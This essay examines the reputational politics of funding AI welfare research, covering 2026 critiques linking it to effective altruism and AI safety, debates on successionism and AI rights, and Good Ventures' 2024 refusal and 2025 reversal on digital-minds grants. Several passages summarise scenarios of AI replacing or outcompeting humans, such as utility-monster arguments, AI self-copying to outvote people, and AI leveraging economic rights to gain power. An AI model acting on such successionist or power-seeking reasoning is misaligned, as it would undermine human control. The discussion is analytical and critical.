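The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) says the connection began at a 2012 lunch with MacAskill, who became Bankman-Fried's moral adviser. Torres, who calls the movement a dangerous cult, lists FTX first among its failings.

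The FTX scandal had nothing to do with AI sentience, so people will hold it against a study of the subject only if they connect FTX with effective altruism and effective altruism with the study. Suppose that 30% of an audience make the first connection and a third of those also make the second. The scandal could then affect how 10% of the audience see the research. Among people who follow AI policy closely, nearly all may make both connections. The scandal could therefore matter a good deal to the officials and fellow donors a foundation deals with, even if most of the public never connects it with the field.

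The second blow to effective altruism was political. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, an under secretary, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian". Nolan and Forlini attribute the hostility to the movement's warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, which hinder the administration's efforts to avoid AI regulation. They also describe the movement as an easy target. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% of respondents were left-leaning, 75% were white and nearly 69% were men, with an average age of 32.

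These attacks criticised effective altruists for favouring AI regulation and hardly mentioned concern for AI welfare. Association with AI safety may therefore be harming the reputation of AI welfare researchers, whereas safety funders usually worry that AI welfare will harm the reputation of AI safety.

Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software and defence company Palantir, compared people who warn about AI with Lenin's revolutionary vanguard in an article for The Free Press. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) also says that effective altruists see no reason why one country or one species should take precedence, and that to them "shrimp welfare is an urgent priority". Whether shrimp can suffer has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Sankar mentioned shrimp welfare because it makes the people giving the warnings look ridiculous, and AI welfare could be used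 in the same way.

Criticism had already spread in the other direction in February, when Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, started from AI welfare and blamed effective altruism for it. The *Wall Street Journal* had just profiled Amanda Askell, the Anthropic philosopher who led the writing of Claude's constitution. Writing in the online magazine spiked, Orlowski presented the constitution as the product of a misanthropic, "ultra-utilitarian" movement. Being unsure whether Claude is a moral patient is very different from wanting human rights for robots, but a reader who already distrusts effective altruism has little reason to check whether the title is accurate.

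### What AI welfare costs AI safety

The argument that did most to turn AI welfare against AI safety came from Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he argued that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, roughly the view that the right thing to do is whatever produces the most well-being. Utilitarians usually give equal weight to everyone's well-being, regardless of species. If AI systems could be much happier than people, a strict utilitarian might prefer a universe full of AI systems to one full of people.

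The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "utility monster" for a being that gets far more well-being from resources than others do. Suppose that a given amount of electricity produces one unit of well-being when a person uses it and 100 when an AI does. A utilitarian would give all the electricity to the AI to maximise total well-being, and would continue to do so after the people had died. Hendrycks thinks some people at AI companies find this vision so attractive that they "might risk human extinction to achieve it".

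Effective altruists discussed the essay in a thread on their forum titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The original poster recommended it as an example of effective altruists being "fairly stereotyped" for once. Others replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian can still want people to stay in control, because AI systems may have no well-being, be miserable, or fail to build a flourishing future.

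One commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, which slave owners would have disliked too. Taken on its own, this complaint seems to me only half right as philosophy. People often reject moral theories because of what they imply, and "everyone should die" is about as bad as implications get. But Hendrycks needs to show which premise is wrong, because the premise that species doesn't matter in itself also supports much ordinary decency towards animals.

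In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks (2026) proposes a theory of what AI systems have reason to care about. He starts from the fact that people can copy, pause, branch or merge an AI, so ideas of survival and self-interest built for single biological lives break down. One commenter objected that the theory seems to give a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Another feared that if closeness determines moral weight, the theory could excuse sexism. Whatever the theory's merits, writing it shows that Hendrycks doesn't consider the subject off limits.

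In November, AI Frontiers, the magazine that had published Hendrycks's essay, ran a broader attack. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and that humanists should lead instead. The pledges of Anthropic's staff give some support to the first complaint, since people whose fortunes depend on an AI company have a reason not to stop it. The second complaint needs separate evidence, because someone can own Anthropic shares and still want humans to stay in charge.

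The same magazine also published an article from the other side, Jeff Sebo's *A Philosopher’s Guide to AI Welfare*. Sebo distinguishes consciousness, sentience and agency as three ways in which something could matter morally, and points out that AI, unlike animals, may have one without the others. This weakens the utility monster argument, because a highly capable AI might pursue goals without enjoying anything, and replacing people with it would then destroy well-being even by a utilitarian's count. Much of AI welfare research involves finding out which of these properties a system has.

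On 25 September, 16 days after Hendrycks's essay appeared, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, used his phrase in a headline about Anthropic's staff. *‘Suicidal Compassion’* (Sibarium, 2026) focused on Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whom the company had hired to work on AI safety and who helped write Claude's constitution. Sibarium quoted a May 2025 blog post in which Carlsmith wrote that "we have to be able to talk about slavery" when discussing AI. The article also included his qualification, "I'm not saying AI is slavery", but it ran under a headline claiming that Anthropic officials think AI might be justified in going rogue.

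This attack used AI welfare against AI safety more clearly than any other in 2026. Carlsmith's job was to reduce the risk of AI taking over, and the article raised doubts about whose side he was on. Such doubts are worse for a safety researcher than looking eccentric, because an official may take advice from an eccentric but will hesitate to take it from someone who might sympathise with the AI systems.

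Like the Free Beacon, the Patriot Post was critical. Its *Does AI Deserve Human Rights?* (2026) called Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models an attack on human dignity and part of a sustained campaign to make people treat AI as conscious. The criticism did not come only from conservatives. In *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness* (2026), Naaman and Pasquale, who teach information science and law at Cornell, called current worries about AI consciousness a proxy battle over moral and legal protection for AI. They argued that no empirical test can establish consciousness without further interpretation. They are right, but the same is true of tests for pain in crabs, which governments have still found useful.

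Carlsmith was writing on his own blog, and the ban on cruelty was a company's usage policy. None of these writers was attacking a grant, and all of this material would have remained public even if a foundation had stopped funding AI sentience research.

### Who wants AI to succeed humanity

Much of this criticism is a reaction to successionism, the view that AI should succeed humanity. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a fuller definition by the journalist Sigal Samuel, who describes successionists as people who see AI as "our rightful heir" and would hand over the world to it even if humans went extinct.

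Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that AI could displace us and that "we should not resist succession". According to the same article, Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* describes entrepreneur Daniel Faggella's view that the purpose of AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind. It also quotes computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says the few people who hold such beliefs occupy "stations of great influence".

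Page and Sutton are known for building technology, not for work on AI welfare. Many of the people most worried about AI care about non-human minds and reject succession. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, answer the question *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* with "We do!" They expect that the AI systems that replaced us would create nothing of value, which they call a great tragedy.

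Torres thinks the term successionism excludes too many people who deserve the same criticism. In Torres's view, Sam Altman of OpenAI doesn't appear to be a successionist, but Altman has said that people must merge with machines to survive. Torres argues that biological humans would die out in that future too, because their enhanced descendants would find them useless and in the way. Someone could want to merge with a machine without sharing that prediction or welcoming that outcome.

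Some effective altruists come closer to the position their critics describe. A few argue that the usual case for delaying AI rests on a preference for the human species, and that an impartial concern for welfare wouldn't support it. *A reflection on the posts I have written*, another forum essay, says it is hard to be confident that AI systems with abilities rivaling the human brain's would lack a rich inner life. But someone can believe that AI systems may have rich inner lives without supporting the replacement of people with them.

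To get from AI welfare to successionism, a person has to accept that AI systems can have welfare, that their welfare counts as much as ours, that replacing us would produce more welfare overall, and that this gain would justify replacing us. AI welfare research bears mainly on the first claim and partly on the third. A negative utilitarian could accept the first two and still want nobody to build such systems, for fear that they would suffer.

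One commenter in the forum thread also raised the practical objection that even a successionist who wants a universe of happy machines needs AI that reliably pursues happiness, so the safety problem remains. A second commenter replied that a badly aligned AI might still be very good at maximising its own well-being. That could happen if the AI ended up with well-being as its goal, but nobody has offered much reason to expect this.

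### Rights, personhood and the state bans

Much of the hostility to AI welfare comes from hostility to AI rights. Someone can want companies to avoid making AI systems suffer without wanting those systems to own property or vote, just as most supporters of animal welfare don't want animals to vote. At least one argument for AI rights also has nothing to do with welfare.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that human-level AI systems will by default have goals that people don't share, and that this will put the two sides in strategic competition. They model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. The payoffs below are invented to show the structure, with the humans' payoff first:

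| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Humans get a payoff of 5 instead of 3 by attacking a peaceful AI, and 1 instead of 0 by attacking a hostile one. The AI faces the same choice, so both attack and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each. Salib and Goldstein want to change the payoffs by letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, so that both sides gain from trade. If trade raised the payoff for mutual peace from 3 to 6, neither side would benefit from attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still do better by attacking a hostile one, so each would also need to trust the other to keep the peace.

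Salib and Goldstein think giving AI systems a right to basic welfare would do little for human safety. Their proposal does not depend on whether AI systems can feel anything, and a donor could reject it and still fund research on sentience.

Hoel and Aguirre expect rights to have the opposite effect. Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, so their paper also counts as criticism from within AI safety. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) summarises their central argument that rights exist to give their holders freedom from control, so giving rights to AI means losing control of it. AI systems can also copy themselves. If an AI could vote and doubled its number of copies every day, within 28 days its copies would outvote the roughly 155 million Americans who voted in 2024.

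Votes for AI are a remote prospect, and Hoel and Aguirre worry more that AI will gain rights indirectly, through companies. The law already treats companies as persons for some purposes, which lets them own property, sign contracts and spend money to influence elections. Delaware is exploring a type of company that an AI agent could run alone. An AI in charge of one would in practice hold the company's rights, and could then argue for more. Salib and Goldstein see contracts and property as a way to keep the peace, whereas Hoel and Aguirre see them as the start of a slippery slope. The disagreement is largely about whether an AI with some economic power would be content with trade or would use that power to get more.

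Hoel and Aguirre partly blame growing concern for AI's moral welfare for the pressure to grant AI rights. Yet they also recommend that developers build "qualiaphobic" systems, with as little capacity for consciousness as possible, so that people can deny them personhood in good conscience. This proposal depends on some of the AI welfare field's own research, because developers would have to know which designs make consciousness more or less likely, and finding out is one of the field's main projects.

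State legislators have been quicker to act, and they evidently group AI with animals too. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, by Hoel and Aguirre's count. Heather Alexander, in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, says that several states have moved to ban legal status for AI and to reject the possibility of AI consciousness, and argues that they should keep their options open. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects in a single sentence. Utah passed a similarly broad law in 2024.

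These laws are weak evidence that AI welfare research carries political risk. Idaho passed its law before Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA made the news and two years before Anthropic hired Fish, so it can't have been a reaction to either. Politicians also risk almost nothing by supporting a personhood ban, since no powerful group opposes it, and a ban doesn't stop anyone from studying sentience. The bills show that a funder who appears to favour AI rights would be on the losing side in several legislatures. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* warns that this could change quickly, for example after a dramatic incident or if AI companies lobbied for protections, and that politicians might connect digital minds with older disputes such as immigration. A donor would then face a partisan issue, which can be harder to deal with than an unpopular one.

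### What would show that AI welfare costs AI safety support

The attacks of 2026 show that critics find AI welfare useful, but not that readers changed their minds about AI safety. Polling gives some reason to doubt that they did. Nolan and Forlini report that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign against effective altruism. In a *Politico* poll, 63% of Americans thought that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so the central claim of AI safety was evidently still widely accepted even though its best-known advocates were unpopular.

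But the poll measured fear of AI, and people can share that fear while distrusting the organisations that work on it. It also can't show whether concern would have risen even further without the attacks. In a single month, Suleyman warned about model welfare, Hendrycks and Sankar published their essays, the Department of War posted its slogan and the Free Beacon attacked Carlsmith, so changes in a national poll can't isolate the effects of AI welfare.

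An experiment could test whether controversy about AI sentience research spreads to linked causes. Researchers would describe the same AI safety organisation to two randomly chosen groups, tell one of them that its main donor also funds research on AI sentience, and ask both whether they support the organisation's proposals. A third group could be told that the donor funds shrimp welfare instead, which would show whether a link to AI sentience reduces support more than a link to another unusual cause.

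Detecting a small effect would take a large sample. If 63% of the first group supported the proposals, researchers would need about 4,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 60%, and about 380 in each to detect a drop to 53%. The larger study is affordable with the general public, but there aren't enough congressional staff who work on AI to run it with them. A study of those staff, whose opinion matters most to a policy funder, would detect only a large effect.

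A funder could estimate how much controversy over AI welfare reduces AI safety groups' access to Congress by comparing groups whose donors also fund AI welfare with similar groups whose donors don't. Suppose the first set could get meetings with 40 out of 100 congressional offices before a wave of hostile coverage and 30 afterwards, while the second set went from 40 to 36. The general change in mood would then account for four of the lost meetings, and the association with AI welfare for about six. The accuracy of this estimate would depend on how well the groups were matched. Groups that share a donor with AI welfare may also be closer to effective altruism, and might have lost those six meetings for that reason instead.

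Direct testimony would also help. If an official withdrew support for a safety bill and cited a sponsor's link to AI welfare as the reason, that would be stronger evidence than a dozen hostile articles, though officials don't always give their real reasons.

Even if this effect were measured, it wouldn't establish how much a particular grant harms a funder's reputation. A critic who couldn't mention AI sentience might have used shrimp, as Sankar did, or FTX. The harm from the grant is the damage critics do with it beyond what they would have done anyway. That could be small for a funder already known for effective altruism, because its critics have plenty of other material, but larger for a funder with no such history, because the grant would give critics their first opportunity.

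## Why Good Ventures declined to fund digital minds in 2024 and reconsidered in 2025

Good Ventures declined to make grants on AI sentience, although a few such grants would not have given people their first opportunity to criticize it. Critics had linked the foundation with effective altruism long before June 2024. Foundations rarely leave much of a record of such refusals, but Dustin Moskovitz, one of Good Ventures' two donors, spent hours answering critics of the decision on a public forum.

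### What the foundation announced

Good Ventures wrote that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would close no whole programme and expected to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas, but by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. It had expanded quickly over the previous couple of years, and working on so many causes had stretched it "too thin". It wanted fewer strategies that its leaders had time for and felt "more bought in" to. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and admitted that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities, some of which it hoped other donors would take.

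Good Ventures also made clear that the decision was its own, not that of the staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 June (Berger, 2024, *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*). He apologised to the grantees and warned that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk. He gave digital minds as an example of "a new potential focus area" that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund, and he asked anyone interested in funding such research to get in touch.

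Neither organisation published a list of the sub-causes that Good Ventures was leaving. When readers asked for one, a commenter listed those they knew about: wild animal welfare, invertebrate welfare, digital minds and gene editing. According to Berger, digital minds didn't belong on that list because Good Ventures was declining to start funding it, whereas it was leaving the other three.

The distinction is not entirely clear, because Good Ventures had already funded research on digital minds. Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* records a grant of $210,552 in September 2021 for a project on AI consciousness and moral patienthood. Open Philanthropy recommended another $237,931 for the same project to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The two grants, totaling about $448,000, supported postdoctoral researchers, students, publications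 and workshops. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford collaborated on the work. Open Philanthropy categorized both grants under potential risks from advanced AI.

Berger and the commenter each had a point. Digital minds had never been a focus area, so there was none to close, but staff had been able to fund the subject as part of their work on AI risk. Berger's wording covered "research on the potential moral patienthood of digital minds" in general, so on a natural reading it also ruled out another Montreal grant.

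### Attention and energy

Moskovitz came to feel that readers kept misreading him, and he asked them to use "actual quotes" instead of paraphrasing. The request was fair, since the meaning of his comments depends largely on his exact words and on what he was replying to.

One commenter asked why digital minds would take up more of the foundation's bandwidth than technical AI safety grants, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. Moskovitz replied over several comments that he had run short of resources other than money. He listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence", which he called "more finite than capital". While the foundation was expanding, he wrote, "the capital felt ~infinite", and it had assumed the same of everything else. Effective altruists themselves caused some of the drain by messaging him privately and arguing in public about where the foundation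 should draw its borders.

Small funding areas take more of a donor's time per dollar than large ones. If each area takes 40 hours a year, one with $100 million in grants takes 24 minutes per million dollars, while one with $500,000 takes 80 hours per million. A donor who is short of time but not of money will therefore drop the small areas first, which is consistent with Good Ventures leaving areas that made up less than 5% of its grantmaking. Moskovitz said digital minds was "not a lot of money to fund at this stage", and that he already felt "more than fully occupied with AI Safety".

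A commenter asked why Good Ventures couldn't delegate this work to Open Philanthropy too. Moskovitz wrote that he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much", and that he had disagreed with specific outcomes too often to trust by default. He added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." This makes the shortage of attention much easier to believe, because a large staff is little help to a donor who feels he has to check the work himself.

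None of this explains why he would drop one small area and keep another.

### Low conviction and "pain potential"

Moskovitz came closest to stating a selection rule in a reply to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong. He wrote that in pulling back, the foundation had focused on places "somewhere in the intersection of low conviction + highest pain potential". He added that he meant more than "reputational risks", a phrase he thought made people think too narrowly.

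Under this rule, a donor can keep funding a painful cause if they believe in it strongly enough. Moskovitz gave the example of the foundation's work in national politics, which he believed in even though it made him anxious about retribution. He had less conviction about funding insect welfare instead of the welfare of chickens, cows or pigs. After thinking about it for a long time, he wrote, "I think I could be convinced, but I haven't been yet". He preferred that someone who felt strongly about insects "take the wheel". Each such area added only a small burden, but the burdens kept accumulating.

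He didn't say how much conviction he had about digital minds. He wrote of the affected causes in general, "I generally believe they are all valuable (in expectation anyway)", and said he explicitly saw digital minds "as within the circle of moral concern". Both remarks are compatible with low conviction. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI systems will ever suffer might consider the research excellent value in expectation and still dread defending it to a hostile senator.

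A donor could also have declined on the merits, which commenters in the thread briefly debated. Ozzie Gooen, a researcher, thought most of the work could wait until after artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, because people would then be much better at reasoning about such questions. He expected little or no AI suffering before then. Another commenter replied that people could once have said the same about farm animals, and that factory farming is now hard to undo. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that "post-AGI" might mean two years into a frantic period with vast numbers of digital minds. He thought Gooen was about 75% likely to be right about suffering before AGI, but did not find that very reassuring.

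I find Greenblatt's reply persuasive. Better reasoning after AGI is of limited use if companies have already built their businesses around systems whose moral status nobody checked. But Gooen's view is respectable, and a donor who held it could have declined to fund the field without mentioning reputation. Moskovitz did not include that view among his stated reasons.

### The movement and "Terminator scenarios"

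Habryka had offered two guesses about the donors' reasons. One was that "limited capacity" really meant they did not think the work was valuable. The other was that they had strong opinions about anything that might harm their public reputation or was "generally 'weird' in a way that might impose more costs" on them.

Moskovitz rejected the first guess. He called the second "basically right", but thought the harm fell on "the movement/EA brand and not just us personally". He gave digital minds as his example, writing that such work "primes the idea" that concern about AI safety is about machines becoming conscious ("Terminator scenarios"), when that is only one of many ways AI could lead to catastrophe.

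In the *Terminator* films, a military computer network becomes self-aware and turns on humanity. Most safety researchers worry about capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, which they could do without being aware of anything. Officials who believe that AI becomes dangerous only when it becomes conscious might plausibly worry less on hearing that no AI system is conscious. But Moskovitz offered no evidence that research on digital minds had given anyone this belief, and the films had been spreading it since 1984.

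He later withdrew the affirmation, writing that what he thought he was affirming "seems to be universally misunderstood by readers". He had taken the words after "or" in Habryka's sentence to extend the point beyond reputation, but readers had taken the whole sentence to be about reputation. One reader told him that he seemed to have changed his main reason from reputation to limited capacity. That reader accepted his explanation but thought it reasonable that people had focused on the PR part. Habryka said that he hadn't meant only PR either.

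Moskovitz also said he "didn't mean to argue against the Digital Minds work" and had raised it only to show that his concerns weren't all "personal/selfish ends". He denied thinking the work was bad on balance. Quoting the *Terminator* remark as the reason for the refusal therefore gives it more weight than he did. The remark was an example of a downside he saw, and he partly took back the comment it came from. He also called "PR risk" an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" for the foundation's decision to focus.

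He also expressed concern for the movement elsewhere, writing that he had seen it becoming "less and less appealing to other funders" as the foundation expanded, and that he believed the two trends were related. He was worried about losing potential wealthy allies, who may be put off by things that newspapers wouldn't cover.

### Responsibility for what the money does

Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his grantees did, though he could not know them all. "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise", he wrote. He no longer wanted to be responsible for "that community", "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value).

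"That community" was the rationalists, the movement around LessWrong, whose members try to reason more accurately and often work on AI risk. They value what they call decoupling, or judging an idea separately from its holder's other opinions. Moskovitz thought this had become "a kind of purity test" that brought in people with fringe views. He made his most heated remark in the thread about this, saying he did not want to wake up to find somebody he loathed on a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform".

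Moskovitz made these remarks about who gets invited to speak. They are easy to misapply to digital minds because they appear in the same thread and concern the same round of decisions, but he expressed no such distaste for people who study AI consciousness. He also expected to go on "funding a lot of weird things", so strangeness alone did not disqualify a cause.

Moskovitz's sense of responsibility is still relevant to digital minds. A donor who feels answerable for everything a grantee does can't fund a young field without close involvement, when nobody yet knows which of its researchers will turn out to be sensible. Another commenter suggested the whole explanation was that Moskovitz did not want to fund things he didn't endorse. Moskovitz replied that this "describes some" of it but not everything.

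### Habryka on integrity and other donors

Habryka thought the foundation had misjudged its own reputation. He would be "very surprised" if digital minds in particular were bad for PR, since he expected intelligent people to see at once why someone might study whether the minds we aim to control have moral value. He thought a movement that refused to ask the question had gone wrong. People respect those who follow an argument to an unpopular conclusion, and a funder that visibly avoids such conclusions loses some of that respect.

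He also thought the movement's interest in unusual topics, such as wild animal suffering, decision theory and mind uploading, had attracted a very substantial part of its funding from other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who all made fortunes in technology. If he was right, dropping those topics would drive away the donors Good Ventures hoped would replace it.

Moskovitz said he agreed with the principle "spiritually, and not with the way it is practiced". He found it "pretty counterintuitive" that those donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He also suggested that Habryka treat the episode as evidence of how attractive these ideas were to people he might care about, instead of concluding that "it is the constituents who are wrong!" Habryka conceded that some such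 update was appropriate.

Neither Habryka nor Moskovitz could show what other donors would have done. Both effects are likely to be real, because the same topic can attract some rich people and repel others. Habryka could name three people it had attracted, but Moskovitz was describing people who had stayed away, and such donors don't come forward to explain why. At least one of Habryka's three, McCaleb, has remained interested in consciousness. The Astera Institute, which he founded, plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on how the brain produces conscious experience and intelligent behaviour, according to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. But that work is neuroscience, which doesn't carry the stigma of research on whether chatbots can suffer.

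Habryka had a stake in the outcome. Lightcone works on AI safety but could apparently no longer get grants through Open Philanthropy, and he told Moskovitz he thought the combined portfolio of Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy was bad for the world. But he had also seen how the foundation applied its decision. Based on an email he had received and what others had told him, he thought "reducing the number of core priority areas" described the decision poorly, and that Good Ventures was "blacklisting" particular methods, associations and conclusions, even among people who shared its goals. People he knew who worked on digital minds did so because they thought it would help AI turn out well, and he thought the work was directly relevant to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

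Moskovitz partly agreed with Habryka on this point. He wrote that the foundation had first tried "to take a scalpel to the problem", but he could not predict from his first impressions of a grant how it would turn out, so the foundation needed "broad strokes". Habryka found this summary reasonable and said that the announcement should have made it clearer. This approach would explain how a donor could refuse to fund a whole area while thinking that many of the grants in it were good.

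### The bad press and where it fell

Another commenter objected that nearly all the hostile coverage of effective altruism over the previous year had concerned areas that Good Ventures would go on funding, such as the risk of AI catastrophe, or subjects such as FTX and billionaire philanthropy in general. The commenter could find only a few offhand remarks about digital sentience, so the foundation seemed to be cutting the wrong things if it wanted to avoid bad press.

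Moskovitz agreed that there would "definitely still be a lot of negative attention", but said he came from "the 'less is less' school of PR", meaning that he expected fewer targets to draw fewer attacks, even if the biggest targets stayed.

The abandoned sub-causes made up less than 5% of grantmaking. If journalists criticized causes in proportion to spending, fewer than two of 40 hostile articles would be about these, so finding almost none would mean little. If odd causes attracted three times their share of hostility, there could have been as many as six. The commenter's observation therefore suggests that odd causes had not drawn criticism far out of proportion to their size, but it doesn't rule out that they would later. By the autumn of 2026, critics were using shrimp welfare and AI welfare to attack the whole movement.

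A commenter who worked outside these circles had partly predicted this. He reported that even his highly educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI minds, and often flatly disagreed with it. He thought he could write a good hit piece about rich people in Silicon Valley who put their "digital mind AI hobby horse" ahead of millions of real minds already suffering. He admitted that a few friends are weak evidence, but their reactions are at least some evidence against Habryka's confidence that intelligent people would understand.

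### Other funders, an endowment and the Boudin case

Moskovitz said repeatedly that he wanted other people to fund this work. When asked whether anyone should fund artificial sentience, he replied that he was "explicitly pro-funding by others". He hoped another funder would support work on digital minds and "also engage with the intellectual and comms work". Additional funders would share the work of making and defending decisions, as well as the risk.

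One commenter doubted that the movement could have both more funders and better PR. The commenter argued that new donors might care less than Good Ventures about how their grants affected AI safety, and that FTX had shown how much damage a careless donor could do. Moskovitz replied that spreading risks across funders "mitigates some of them, some of the time".

Moskovitz's own experience suggests that a new funder may not do much for Good Ventures' reputation. He wrote that the existence of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX foundation had not protected him, because to outsiders he was "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'". If outsiders can't tell one donor from another, another funder's grant on AI sentience will embarrass Good Ventures nearly as much as its own would. A new funder would relieve Moskovitz of the work of choosing and defending grants, but perhaps not of the *Terminator* association.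 This fits his insistence that attention and energy mattered as well as reputation.

Another proposal was an endowment, a form of regranting in which Good Ventures would give one large sum to a legally independent organisation that would choose the final recipients. If the organisation funded something odd, Good Ventures could say that it had no control over the decision.

Moskovitz had once proposed this himself. His team told him, "quite correctly" in his view, that it was naive to expect critics to accept the excuse. He gave the example of Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney whom voters recalled. Moskovitz wrote that many people in the city reviled him and his wife for supporting Boudin, though he had voted neither for Boudin nor in the recall. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. The foundation published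 a statement explaining this, which "helped a little on the margin" but did not change the story much.

The case shows that people can blame a donor for a grantee's actions that the donor neither intended nor knew about, and that a correction may achieve little. But it's a poor test of whether an endowment would protect a donor. Good Ventures funded the group directly, with no independent body in between, and the story concerned a bitter local election in which many people had reason to look for someone to blame. Far fewer people would be interested in a philosopher who received a fellowship from an endowed fund. An endowment would probably have reduced the exposure without ending it.

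Habryka supported an endowment for a different reason. He agreed that Good Ventures would still bear the reputational risk, and he disliked using intermediaries to hide an association, but he thought an endowment would be worthwhile because it would create a funder with independent judgment. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea in some years if "real plurality" proved impossible by other means.

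Commenters also debated whether a new donor could work through Open Philanthropy. One anonymous commenter had heard that staff were told to stop working on the dropped areas altogether, not just to find other money for them. Berger replied that Open Philanthropy was open to working on those areas with a new funder, and noted that his post had twice invited such funders. Habryka doubted that a new donor could trust the staff to ignore Moskovitz's preferences, and suggested that anyone bringing more than about $200 million would do better to set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz responded that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and offered to leave the board.

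### What the thread can prove about motive

Moskovitz's comments are good evidence of which reasons he was prepared to give, but weaker evidence of how much each one mattered. He wrote that he was "not detailing specific decisions" because people would use additional information as "additional attack surface area", and that he chose "to be less legible instead". So the fact that he didn't mention a reason doesn't show that it played no part.

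Funders tell departing grantees that their work was valuable whether or not they believe it, so that line in the announcement proves very little. His admission that he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement is more credible, because it was embarrassing to make and brought him no obvious benefit.

Moskovitz was also only one of the two donors. The announcement came from the foundation he shares with Cari Tuna, and it mentioned time, energy and the leaders' buy-in, but not reputation, responsibility for grantees or the *Terminator* films. Nothing he wrote shows that Tuna shared his reasons or gave them the same weight. Habryka called his own account of the donors' motives a "best guess".

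The causes Good Ventures dropped might be better evidence of its reasons than anyone's explanation. If limited attention had been the only problem, it should have dropped dull small causes about as often as strange ones. The four on the commenter's list, including digital minds, all sound odd or contentious, which suggests that something besides attention was involved. But people who follow unusual causes compiled that list from what they happened to hear, and they might easily have missed a small programme such as one on vaccine logistics. An outsider could check this properly with complete lists of the causes Good Ventures dropped and the small sub-causes it kept.

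Even a complete list could not separate the effect of weak conviction from that of pain, because Moskovitz said it took both to put a cause in danger. It remains unknown, perhaps even to him, whether he would have funded work on digital minds if it had carried no stigma, or put up with the stigma if he had found the case more convincing.

The timing suggests another influence, which he did not discuss. Open Philanthropy had spent its first decade looking for enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, so a new cause was welcome because it helped use up the money. By 2024 the foundation was approaching the level of spending its founders wanted, as Berger (2025) explained the following March in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. From then on, a new cause would increasingly have to displace an old one, which alone would have made any donor choosier.

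### The update of October 2025

According to an update added beneath Berger's original post on 1 October 2025, Good Ventures was now "open to supporting" digital minds projects that Open Philanthropy recommended. It made a weaker commitment to right-of-center AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as futurism, where it would consider more proposals case by case. Open Philanthropy was still deciding where digital minds work should "slot in" and whether to invite public applications.

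The update gave no reason for the change and played down its importance. Open Philanthropy did not think any of this was "a huge update", because it was increasingly working with other donors and expected to be able to fund the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures. This reasoning was partly right. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed more than $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, more than double those donors' total for the year before. But roughly four-fifths still came from Good Ventures, so its permission mattered a great deal.

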